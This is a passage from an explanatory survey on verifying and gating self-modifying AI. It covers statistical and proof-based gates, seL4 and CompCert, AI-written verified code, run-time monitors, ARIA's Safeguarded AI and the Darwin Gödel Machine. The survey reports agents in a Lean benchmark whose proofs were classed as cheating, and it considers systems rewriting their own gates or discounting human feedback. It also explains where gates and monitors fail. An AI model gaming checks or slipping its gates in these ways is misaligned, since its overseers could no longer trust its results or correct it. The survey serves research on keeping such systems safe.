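Scrivens calls the number of safe modifications a gate accepts its "utility", and he treats an infinite number as endless self-improvement. But a safe modification can be useless. A coding agent could rename one variable per round forever, and a gate that accepted every renaming would satisfy both conditions.

With a fixed ball of radius *r*, the gate can accept infinitely many modifications, but the system never gets further than *r* from where it began. If performance changes by at most *G* per unit of distance, no series of accepted modifications can gain more than *G* · *r*. The 500 accepted modifications can't have been successive random steps, since three of those would typically have taken the network out of the ball. In another experiment, the network followed the direction of steepest improvement for 200 accepted steps. It ended up close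 to the edge of the ball, and its performance rose by 2.95 per cent.

To get further, Scrivens chains balls together. The system moves to the best point it found. Engineers then verify that point, measure a new margin and constant, and draw a new ball around it. He tried chains of ten balls on the obstacle course and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The gains in the table are averages over five runs, and the other figures come from single runs.

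| Task | Definition of safe | Margin, first to last ball | Radius, first to last ball | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle course | Robot stays out of the obstacles | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.007 | 10.4 per cent |
| Reacher | Average reward is at least −20 | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 4.31 points of reward |
| Reacher with obstacles | Arm stays out of the obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | 3.21 points of reward |

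The balls grew only in the plain Reacher task. Safety in this task was defined as high reward, so training for reward was bound to raise the margin, though Scrivens finds it remarkable that improvement made the system safer. With obstacles, the best route apparently runs close to them, and the balls shrank until the arm hardly changed. Its reward stopped rising after the sixth ball. In one of the five runs, the gate also accepted six unsafe modifications out of 400. A sound gate would accept none, so at least one estimate of *L* must have been too low.

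Chaining therefore removes the fixed boundary but doesn't guarantee endless progress. If each ball has half the radius of the one before, all the later balls together extend the reach by at most the radius of the present ball. Each link also requires verifying a system the designers have never seen, which is the problem the gate was supposed to solve.

The balls are even smaller when the constant has to be proven rather than estimated. For a network with 17,408 parameters, Scrivens's estimated constant allowed a radius of 0.0238, while the constant he calculated analytically allowed only 0.00003. Cautious bounds cause a similar problem when larger networks are verified in practice.

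### Two tests on language models

Scrivens also tested the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. He trained 147,456 additional weights on Wikipedia text for 30 steps. He called a modified model safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, stayed below twice the value after training, which was 16.3. To estimate *L*, he changed the weights in 100 random directions and multiplied the steepest slope by five. All 50 random modifications he then tested inside the ball were safe. Of 100 outside it, 8 were unsafe. He estimates that the gate accepts 35.2 per cent of safe modifications.

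Low perplexity has little to do with safety as most people understand it. A model that predicts Wikipedia articles well can also write good instructions for a burglary. Fifty successes are also consistent with a failure rate of several per cent.

Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector, so the estimated constant didn't determine it. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the constant of 0.168 would have given a radius of 97. The unsafe modifications were all more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the center. If any of them were within 97, the constant was too low. Inside the ball, increases in perplexity used up at most 0.05 of the margin, so the accepted modifications made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text.

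The larger test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained about 1.26 million additional weights for 200 steps. If a step stayed inside the current ball, the gate accepted it at once. Otherwise it gave the model ten adversarial prompts and drew a new ball if the answers were safe. The distance check accepted 158 steps, and the other 42 passed the prompts. The model's error on its training task fell from 9.64 to 1.75, and the weights moved 234 times the radius of a ball. The 42 prompt checks took about 21 minutes, and running them on all 200 steps would have taken about 100.

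When Scrivens repeated the test with 50 prompts, the distance check accepted a similar share of steps, but 20 of the 49 full checks failed. The final model failed too, with a score of 0.98. He concludes that the method works with any safety check, but a gate that admitted only safe modifications and undid the rest would have ended with a model that passed. There is also a mathematical problem, because the share of prompts a model answers safely has no Lipschitz constant. Each answer either passes or fails, so the share changes in jumps.

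### Where the gap comes from

The ball gate is a classifier in Scrivens's sense, although he attributes the gap between 87.2 and 500,000 to the difference between classification and verification. It accepts a modification if one feature, the distance from the start, is below a threshold, and he states that his theorem applies to any binary decision rule. The ball gate is exempt only because no unsafe modification lies inside the ball, so the theorem's assumption that safe and unsafe modifications overlap fails for this feature. A learned gate that used the same distance could be exempt for the same reason.

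The overlap depends on which information the gate uses. In the robot example, the simulation always produces the same result for the same 240 parameters, so a complete set of parameters is either safe or unsafe, and there is no overlap. Overlap appears only when the gate reduces the parameters to a few features. Some of the learned gates received all 240 parameters, so the theorem doesn't explain why they failed. They probably failed because 1,000 examples weren't enough to learn such a complicated boundary. A deep network that classified every training example correctly still made many mistakes on new ones.

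Better evidence can greatly shrink the gap. If the single number in the worked example is a noisy measurement, averaging 36 independent measurements cuts the noise to a sixth and raises the separation from 1 to 6. With the same total risk over a million rounds, the limit is then about 894,000 safe modifications, more than the verifier in the table accepts. This works only if the overlap comes from noise, such as the luck of which test tasks came up. Measuring the same statistic of the same weights 36 times would not help.

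The verifier's acceptance rate of one half is also an assumption. Scrivens gets it by making the modifications small enough that about half land inside the ball. His results are a good argument against relying for a million rounds on a test that takes little compute and has a fixed error rate, but they don't show that testing itself must fail.

### A Gödel machine that uses statistics

A statistical version of Schmidhuber's proof-searching machine relies on gathering more evidence. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a test, whose error rate the designers control, in place of a proof that a rewrite helps. The current agent and the patched agent attempt the same fresh tasks, and the gate compares their scores. As with the original machine, the guarantee covers improvement on a declared score, not safety itself.

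One version of the test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each task, bets half of what it has that the patched agent will do better than the old one. Its money grows by half if only the patched agent succeeds, halves if only the old agent succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. When the patch isn't an improvement, these bets don't make money on average, and a theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The gate can therefore check the results after every task and accept the patch as soon as it has 40 units, which takes at least ten wins. An ordinary significance test would lose its guarantee if the gate checked it repeatedly like this.

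The second ingredient is a shrinking error budget. For a total risk of 5 per cent, test number *k* may have an error rate of

0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)),

which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second, and so on. All these rates together add up to 5 per cent. So the probability that the gate ever adopts a patch that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent, even if the agent goes on proposing patches forever.

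This schedule is exactly the kind for which Scrivens's theorem predicts that the gate will stop accepting. It doesn't have to, because each test can use more evidence than the last. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of tasks that a simpler test needs, where μ is the true improvement, *a* the allowed error rate and *b* the chance of missing the improvement:

*n* > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/*a*) + √ln(1/*b*))².

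The gate needs about 2,400 tasks in the first test, 5,000 in the hundredth and 10,000 in the millionth to have a 90% chance of detecting a patch that raises the success rate by ten percentage points. Stricter tests are therefore practical as long as the improvements stay large.

Improvements on a fixed score can't stay large forever, because a success rate can't rise above 100 per cent. Smaller improvements take more tasks to confirm, and an improvement of one percentage point takes 100 times as many as one of ten points. The number of tasks needed therefore grows as the system approaches the limit of what the score can measure. If the designers switch to a harder score, the old guarantee doesn't carry over.

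Wu and colleagues show the danger of weak tests using a program that adjusts its own method for numerical integration. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In 76.5 per cent of runs at the looser of two accuracy settings, a gate that used only a quick test on eight tasks adopted at least one patch that wasn't an improvement. They also tried their full procedure on an image classifier, where it accepted the first candidate and rejected the second. This shows that the procedure runs, but it doesn't measure the error rate over many rounds.

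*PACE* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents that rewrite their own instructions. Many such agents reuse one set of test tasks and keep any change that scores higher. If an agent succeeds half the time, its score on 200 tasks will vary by about 3.5 percentage points through luck alone, so it will keep changes that scored higher only by chance. A larger set only delays the problem, because the random variation shrinks slowly while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

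A gate that tolerates small losses can also let performance drift downward. If it accepts any patch up to half a point worse than the present agent, the agent can lose ten points in 20 rounds even though every patch passes. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues studied this effect, under the name "bio-creep", in regularly updated medical prediction models in 2021.

All these guarantees assume that the agent can't alter the test, the supply of fresh tasks or the record of how much of the error budget it has used. They also assume that the tasks stay representative. A coding agent that becomes good at databases may attract more database work, so a patch can change the tasks it should be tested on. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for such shifts, but Wu and colleagues note that nobody has proved the combined method safe.

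### When self-modification spoils learning

The results so far concern how a safety gate might hold back improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that unlimited self-modification can also undermine the system's ability to learn.

The argument starts with a classic question in learning theory: how many examples does a learner need before good results on them reliably predict good results on new ones? The answer depends on how flexible the learner is, as measured by its capacity, or VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that the learner's available predictors can label in every possible way. Some finite number of examples is enough for a given accuracy and confidence, whatever the data look like, if and only if the capacity is finite.

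A self-modifying learner can change the family of predictors it chooses from, so Wang and colleagues consider every predictor it could reach through modifications it would accept. They prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if this whole collection has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity at each step isn't enough. For example, a learner might hold only one fixed predictor at a time but be free to replace it with any other. Each family would then have the smallest possible capacity, but the collection would contain every possible predictor.

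Their example is a learner that sorts points on a line into plus and minus by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1, such as *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*, can split the line only once, so it can label two points in any way but can't label three points plus, minus, plus. A polynomial of degree 2 can do that, and in general degree *d* gives a capacity of *d* + 1. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the examples it has.

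Suppose a learner can keep raising the degree of the polynomial it fits, and it has 20 examples labelled by coin toss. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit all of them perfectly, but it will still get about half of all new labels wrong. No single increase in degree looks like a mistake, because a higher degree never makes the best possible fit to the examples worse. Without a limit on the degree, the learner's capacity can grow forever while its examples stay the same. A coding agent can overfit in the same way if it keeps adding tools, stored templates and special cases until it passes every visible test.

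### A gate with two conditions

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a modification only if it meets two conditions.

1. The error on a separate set of validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that a measured error can differ from the true one, with high probability, and τ is the improvement the designers insist on.
2. The new family stays inside a larger family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most *K*.

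The first condition ensures a real improvement. The true error is at most ε above the measured error for the new version and at most ε below it for the old one, so if the measured error falls by 2ε + τ, the true error falls by at least τ. The second condition keeps ε small, since ε grows roughly as √(*K*/*n*) for *n* validation examples. The bound covers every member of the fixed family at once, so the gate can reuse the same validation examples, which the agents described in *PACE* can't safely do.

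In the polynomial example, the designers might fix *K* = 10, which allows degrees up to 9. With 10,000 validation examples, 95 per cent confidence and the constant in the formula set to 1, ε is about 3.6 percentage points. For τ = 1 point, the measured error then has to fall by about 8.2 points. A step that lowers it from 30 to 21 per cent passes, but one that lowers it from 30 to 25 per cent doesn't, even though it may well be a real improvement. With *K* = 1,000, ε rises to about 32 points and no step can pass. Large neural networks have capacities far above 1,000, so the rule in this form would need an enormous number of examples.

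The gate also limits how many modifications it can accept. If the true error starts at 30 per cent, the best predictor in the fixed family has an error of 10 per cent, and each accepted step lowers the error by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 20 steps. Scrivens's second condition requires infinitely many, so this gate fails it. However, all 20 steps would be real improvements, while the ball's 500 accepted modifications may not have improved anything.

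Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Modern neural networks often predict well despite capacities far too large by the standards of the classic theory, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An older remedy from learning theory is to penalize the learner for each additional degree. Such a learner can still approach the best polynomial of any degree, though nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. The paper's proof that a self-modifying system actually loses the guarantee also assumes that the system's score directly rewards higher capacity. Few designers would choose such a score, although a system's score might come close to rewarding capacity if larger versions of the system kept doing better on the available tests.

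Even so, a limit on self-modification can help capability in this setting, although such limits are usually seen as sacrificing capability for safety. The limit lets the system keep learning reliably from its data. Without it, the system may only get better at fitting the examples it has already seen. A limit can also be too tight, because the best predictor may lie outside the fixed family. The designers can raise *K* as they collect more data, so how fast the system can safely grow depends partly on how fast they collect it.

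### Staying correctable

A system that no longer learns reliably may also stop responding properly to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system should remain "teachable", meaning that a limited amount of human feedback can still change its general behaviour. A very flexible system might treat each correction as a special case. For example, if the coding agent is told not to delete a certain customer's files, it may obey for that customer but still delete other customers' files. A system could also modify itself to give less weight to human feedback than to its task score. Tests of its present behaviour might not reveal either problem.

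They suggest testing for this directly by giving the modified system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how far it generalizes from them. The gate would reject any modification that lowers the result below a set minimum. Like the other gates, it helps only if the system can't rewrite it.

Their own experiment provides little evidence so far. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data, either with a limit on total updating or with 2.4 times as much updating. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. After an identical batch of corrections, the limited version improved by 0.50 percentage points on new cases and the other by 0.44, but results within each group varied by more than 0.3 points. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but it's far too small to show that longer training made the classifier harder to correct. The classifier also couldn't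 modify itself.

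## Systems built with proofs, and what the proofs cost

Engineers have worked for years on software in which every change needs a proof, and their experience can help show whether such a rule rules out good changes. In 2009, a group in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* lists "No code change without proof validation" among the project's features. The project shows how much work this requirement creates when people write the proofs, though AI systems have recently begun to take over that work.

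### A kernel with a proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. A mistake in the kernel can defeat every protection built on it, including the rule that keeps a coding agent inside its project folder. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, counts 7,500 of the C lines as verified.

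The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request from a program does, a more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. This holds for any programs running on it, even malicious ones, so nobody has to predict what those programs will do.

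The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code are correct. Klein and colleagues also point out that the proof can't show that the abstract specification describes what users want. But that specification is a third as long as the C code and easier to reason about.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Its developers expected a second kernel to need about eight person-years in all, twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel without a proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost of seL4 at $350 per line and considers this too high for most systems. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof exposed another 144.

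The seL4 kernel lost little speed. The most important measure of its performance is how quickly it passes a message between programs, which took 224 processor cycles. A similar kernel took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 in plain C. The proof did not yet cover seL4's fast message-passing code, although Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to including it.

### Changing a system that already has a proof

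For a self-modifying system, the proof of each new version matters more than the first proof. Klein and colleagues changed seL4 many times while verifying it, and recorded roughly how much effort some of the changes took.

| Change | Work to design and write it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimization | Not stated | Small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New request that combines existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
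| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

Large changes take more work because of invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. For example, certain lists in seL4 must have correct links in both directions. If a new feature adds an invariant, the engineers have to prove that every operation in the kernel preserves it, including those they wrote years earlier. In one case, a new way of replying to messages broke several invariants about access rights. The group made the change anyway, but had to prove complicated conditions for many parts of the code.

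The effort also depends on the size of the property being proved. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that effort on seL4 grew in proportion to the length of the proofs, which grew with the square of the size of the property. At that rate, a property ten times as large takes a hundred times the effort. If engineers can split it into ten equal, independent parts, the total effort falls to a tenth. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* therefore recommends building systems from small modules and using seL4 to isolate them.

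The kernel still changed under the proof gate, but some changes took much more work to prove than others. This supports a weaker version of premise 4, that the best changes may be the hardest to prove rather than impossible to prove. A change that opens new routes to improvement may well affect many parts of a system at once, and such changes take the most work to prove.

### An untrusted inventor and a trusted checker

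CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its main guarantee is that a program it translates successfully will behave as the source program prescribes, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array (Leroy, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*). The guarantee covered the steps from a simplified form of C to assembly code, but the parser before them and the assembler after them had no proof. According to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the work took four person-years and 50,000 lines of code for the proof assistant Coq.

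CompCert gives up more speed than seL4 does. Wikipedia's article *CompCert* says that programs compiled with CompCert often run nearly as fast as those compiled with version 3 of GCC, a widely used compiler, at its lowest level of optimization. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* adds that the lost speed deters people whose software is less critical from using CompCert. Aviation engineers, however, often turn off almost all optimization to make the compiler's output easier to approve, so a formally verified compiler can give them faster programs than their usual practice does.

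Some of CompCert's optimizations use a design that matters more for self-improvement than the compiler does. An optimizer without any proof rewrites the program, and a separate validator compares the two versions. If *S* is the program before the rewrite and *C* the program after it, Leroy and his collaborators prove only that

if Validate(*S*, *C*) = true, then *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*.

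They don't have to prove anything about how the optimizer found *C*. The validator is sound, but it can't also be complete, because by Rice's theorem no program can recognize every pair of equivalent programs. If it rejects a rewrite, the compiler can keep the old version.

Proof assistants use the same division of labour for mathematics. The user, who may be a person or an AI, writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks that each step follows from the axioms and rules. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the proof assistant Lean, solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad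 after people had translated them into Lean.

A system that requires proofs can still take ideas from any source, but it accepts only those that are proved. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem.

### AI systems that write verified code

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to test whether AI agents can do the work that took the seL4 group years. The results are best where people supply the specification. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and let it revise its proof hints whenever verification failed. The agent completed 725 of the 782 tasks in an established collection, or 92.7 per cent, which was 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result.

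Whole software projects are harder. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, converted 43 real code repositories into Lean, with 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting finished 27 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications, so it had partly completed most of the repositories it didn't finish. The specifications it couldn't prove tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it hadn't found, the same kind of fact that made large changes to seL4 laborious. Every agent failed to finish the same ten repositories, though stronger models may since have finished some of them.

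Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent that was free to write its own code replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. The resulting programs were correct but less efficient. These agents proved all 250 specifications when they could write their own code, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. The replacements are direct examples of the cost claim, although five cases can't show how common they are. A specification that limited running time would have ruled out any replacement that exceeded the limit.

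A proof gate also needs protection from the agent. Lean accepts whatever follows from the axioms, so an agent that is allowed to add its own axioms can prove anything. Ye and colleagues restricted the axioms, kept the specifications out of the agents' reach and screened the proofs for other tricks. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed, it failed 14 per cent because the grader classed its attempt as cheating.

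Proofs are getting cheaper mainly because machines now write them, and less because they have become shorter. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines for each line of C. In Vero, GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 to one, but took at most an hour and a half. The comparison is rough, because the languages differ and these programs are far smaller than a kernel. Nobody has yet repeated the seL4 proof with AI agents and published the cost, so it isn't known how much cheaper proofs have become for systems of that kind.

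### Proved, but proved to do what?

A high success rate means little if the specifications require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny code and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately defined specification. For most of them, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right.

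Vempaty and colleagues note that the original method was never meant to prove full correctness, since it relies on tests that run afterwards. Their check also rejects a program that states a good requirement directly instead of referring to a separate definition. So the figures show that "verified" can mean very little, but they don't show that 98 per cent of the programs were wrong.

In a second experiment, AI agents in the group's own system wrote a specification, a program and a proof that had to refer to the specification. On two collections of problems in the language Rust, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only asks for a number that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 then has a valid proof, even though it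 gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

On the harder of the two collections, 535 of 6,870 attempts (7.8 per cent) succeeded from start to finish. The problems differ from those in *AxDafny*, so the gap between 92.7 and 7.8 per cent has several causes. But an agent that writes its own specification can also get the specification wrong, and a proof checker can't detect that error.

Carefully reviewed specifications can also be wrong. While preparing Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. This revealed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The method finds contradictions but doesn't detect when a specification is merely too weak, so people still have to read the specifications.

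### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Proving something about a small guard is often easier than proving it about a whole system. A run-time monitor watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule. A shield replaces the forbidden action with an allowed one. In both cases the guarantee comes from the guard, so it holds whatever the program computes, as with the chess program that can choose only from a list of legal moves.

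Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its speed is *v*, its distance from the wall is *d*, and its brakes slow it at a rate of *a*. It then needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The shield lets the robot's controller do anything that will leave

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*),

and otherwise it brakes. Braking never breaks this condition, because for every metre the robot travels while braking, both sides fall by one metre. So if the condition holds at the start and the controller can't change the shield, the robot never hits the wall.

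At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the robot needs 10 metres to stop. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, it needs 20 metres. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the brakes is now false, so the shield will brake too late and the robot will hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

This approach can't enforce every rule. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone by anything that follows. "Never delete a file outside the project folder" is a safety property, but "eventually answer the user" isn't, because a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so. Designers can often replace a rule of the second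 kind with a deadline and a default answer, as with the step counter that Melo and colleagues proposed.

To enforce a rule such as "the output reveals nothing about the password", the monitor would have to compare runs with different passwords. It could instead enforce a stricter rule, that the program never reads the password file, but this would also block harmless programs that read the file and ignore it. The guard also has to be able to prevent the violation. If the robot is already too close to the wall when the shield starts, no action can prevent a collision.

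### The programme for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from software to the effects of AI on the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that this is the only way to control artificial general intelligence. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests that such an AI should be illegal unless its developers can at least give quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them.

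*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the general plan, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in the model. The AI can use any method to propose actions and find proofs. For the robot, the braking rate is part of the world model and "don't hit the wall" is the specification. Both would be far more complicated for a system that advises governments or designs medicines.

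Andrew Dickson challenges the plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, which physical systems match only approximately. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

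Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of it to start from, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software tools but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

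A reader of Dickson's essay replied that he had picked an unnecessarily difficult version of the proposal. It would be enough to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens, which depends mostly on its software and hardware. Nobody would have to prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. This is a good answer, but it changes what the proof is about. A machine that refuses everything on a list of pathogens might still make a new one, or pieces that a customer can join together.

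Dickson raised two other objections. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected major help with modelling and specification to come only from superhuman AI, which would be too late. The results from 2026 confirm that AI helps with proofs, but provide little evidence about his prediction for modelling and specification. He also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Advocates now also treat this as an open problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British programme for provably safe AI, Ammann writes that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof belongs to the system in question.

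### Britain's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has backed its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million. The programme started in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy supply while a "gatekeeper" checked each result against a specification. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

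The agency has since changed the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were acquiring these abilities so quickly that a separate team no longer seemed worthwhile. The agency then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

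By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Another team would try to break each system. In a similar test in an earlier American military programme, attackers tried to break into vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, that used verified components such as seL4. According to Ammann, the components held up.

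The change of direction is relevant to the argument, although it had several causes. The programme cancelled its work on AI that writes proofs because it expected others to solve that problem. It put off much of the work on physical systems and concentrated on software, where engineers can describe the relevant world exactly. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. She still wants to return to physical systems, for instance by combining a main controller with a monitor that detects problems and a simpler backup controller that takes over.

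### How large a neural network can people verify?

Software proofs have so far covered mostly code that people can read. Modern AI systems consist mainly of neural networks, and proofs about those are much more limited. The property that researchers most often verify is local robustness. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a small distance ε, it means that

*f*(*x′*) gives the same answer as *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within ε of *x*.

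For an image classifier, a proof might show that no slight change in brightness will switch the label on a particular picture from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The proof covers only that picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was right.

Even this can be hard to prove. In a common type of network, each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 100 neurons could in principle produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for the verifier to consider. Faster methods instead calculate the range of each neuron's possible outputs, but this loses information about how the outputs are related. If two neurons both output *x*, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but calculating it from the two ranges alone gives anything between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the result is useless.

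Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web page, puts the limit of formal verification at about a million neurons in specialized cases, for local robustness and for bounds on how fast the output can change. That figure needs confirmation from a better source. The main problem is that these properties only describe how a network's output responds to changes in its input, so a network of any size could satisfy them and still help someone plan a burglary.

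Some approaches avoid analysing the whole network. One interest of Ammann's programme is certificates, which are mathematical functions that prove a property of a system. For a robot that should return to its dock, a certificate could assign zero to the dock and a positive whole number to every other position. If the number falls with every step, the robot must eventually arrive. An AI can search for such a function and a small checker can test it, but the checker needs a correct model of how the robot moves. Tegmark suggests extracting what a network has learned as ordinary code and verifying that. In his example, a network learned to add, and a proof showed that the extracted program adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done anything comparable for a whole language model.

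### Where the limit lies

Which part is hardest depends on what the coding agent has to guarantee.

| Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| It deletes no file outside the project folder | Proving that nothing can bypass the guard, which is feasible |
| Its sorting routine always returns a sorted copy of the list | Proof, which AI systems can increasingly supply |
| Its repairs do what the user wanted | Specification |
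| Its commands to a chemical plant never cause a leak | A correct model of the plant |
| A language model it has trained never helps a criminal | Specification, and then proof |

When the seL4 group started, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was proving that it met its specification, but writing the specification is now becoming the main obstacle. For physical effects, the first obstacle is modeling the world accurately, because a guarantee proved from a wrong model can fail without warning. Proofs about large neural networks are still out of reach, and better proof methods alone wouldn't help much while nobody can define harmful advice exactly.

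None of this shows that proof stops a system from being creative. The coding agent could train a new model by any method and run it behind the folder guard. The designers would still have to test whether the new model was better than the old one or gave worse advice.

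## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2024 several groups have built agents that edit their own code and rely on test scores instead of proofs. The best documented is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which started from one very simple coding agent (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the agent's actions, and a small program gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The second tool could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The agent could rewrite this program, including its own instructions, tools and working routine, but it couldn't change the language model.

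### How the machine keeps and selects its variants

Each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine has four steps.

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

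The gate in step 4 is very lax, because an agent that scores lower than its parent still gets in. Scores matter mainly when the machine picks parents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050, while one that solves a fifth and has no children gets 0.047, so the machine is almost as likely to pick the second agent.

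After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate, because selecting the highest scorer on 50 tasks partly selects for luck.

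The agents gave themselves a tool that replaces one passage in a file and leaves the rest alone. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one. These changes wouldn't surprise a software engineer, but the designers hadn't listed them in advance, so the agents showed some creativity.

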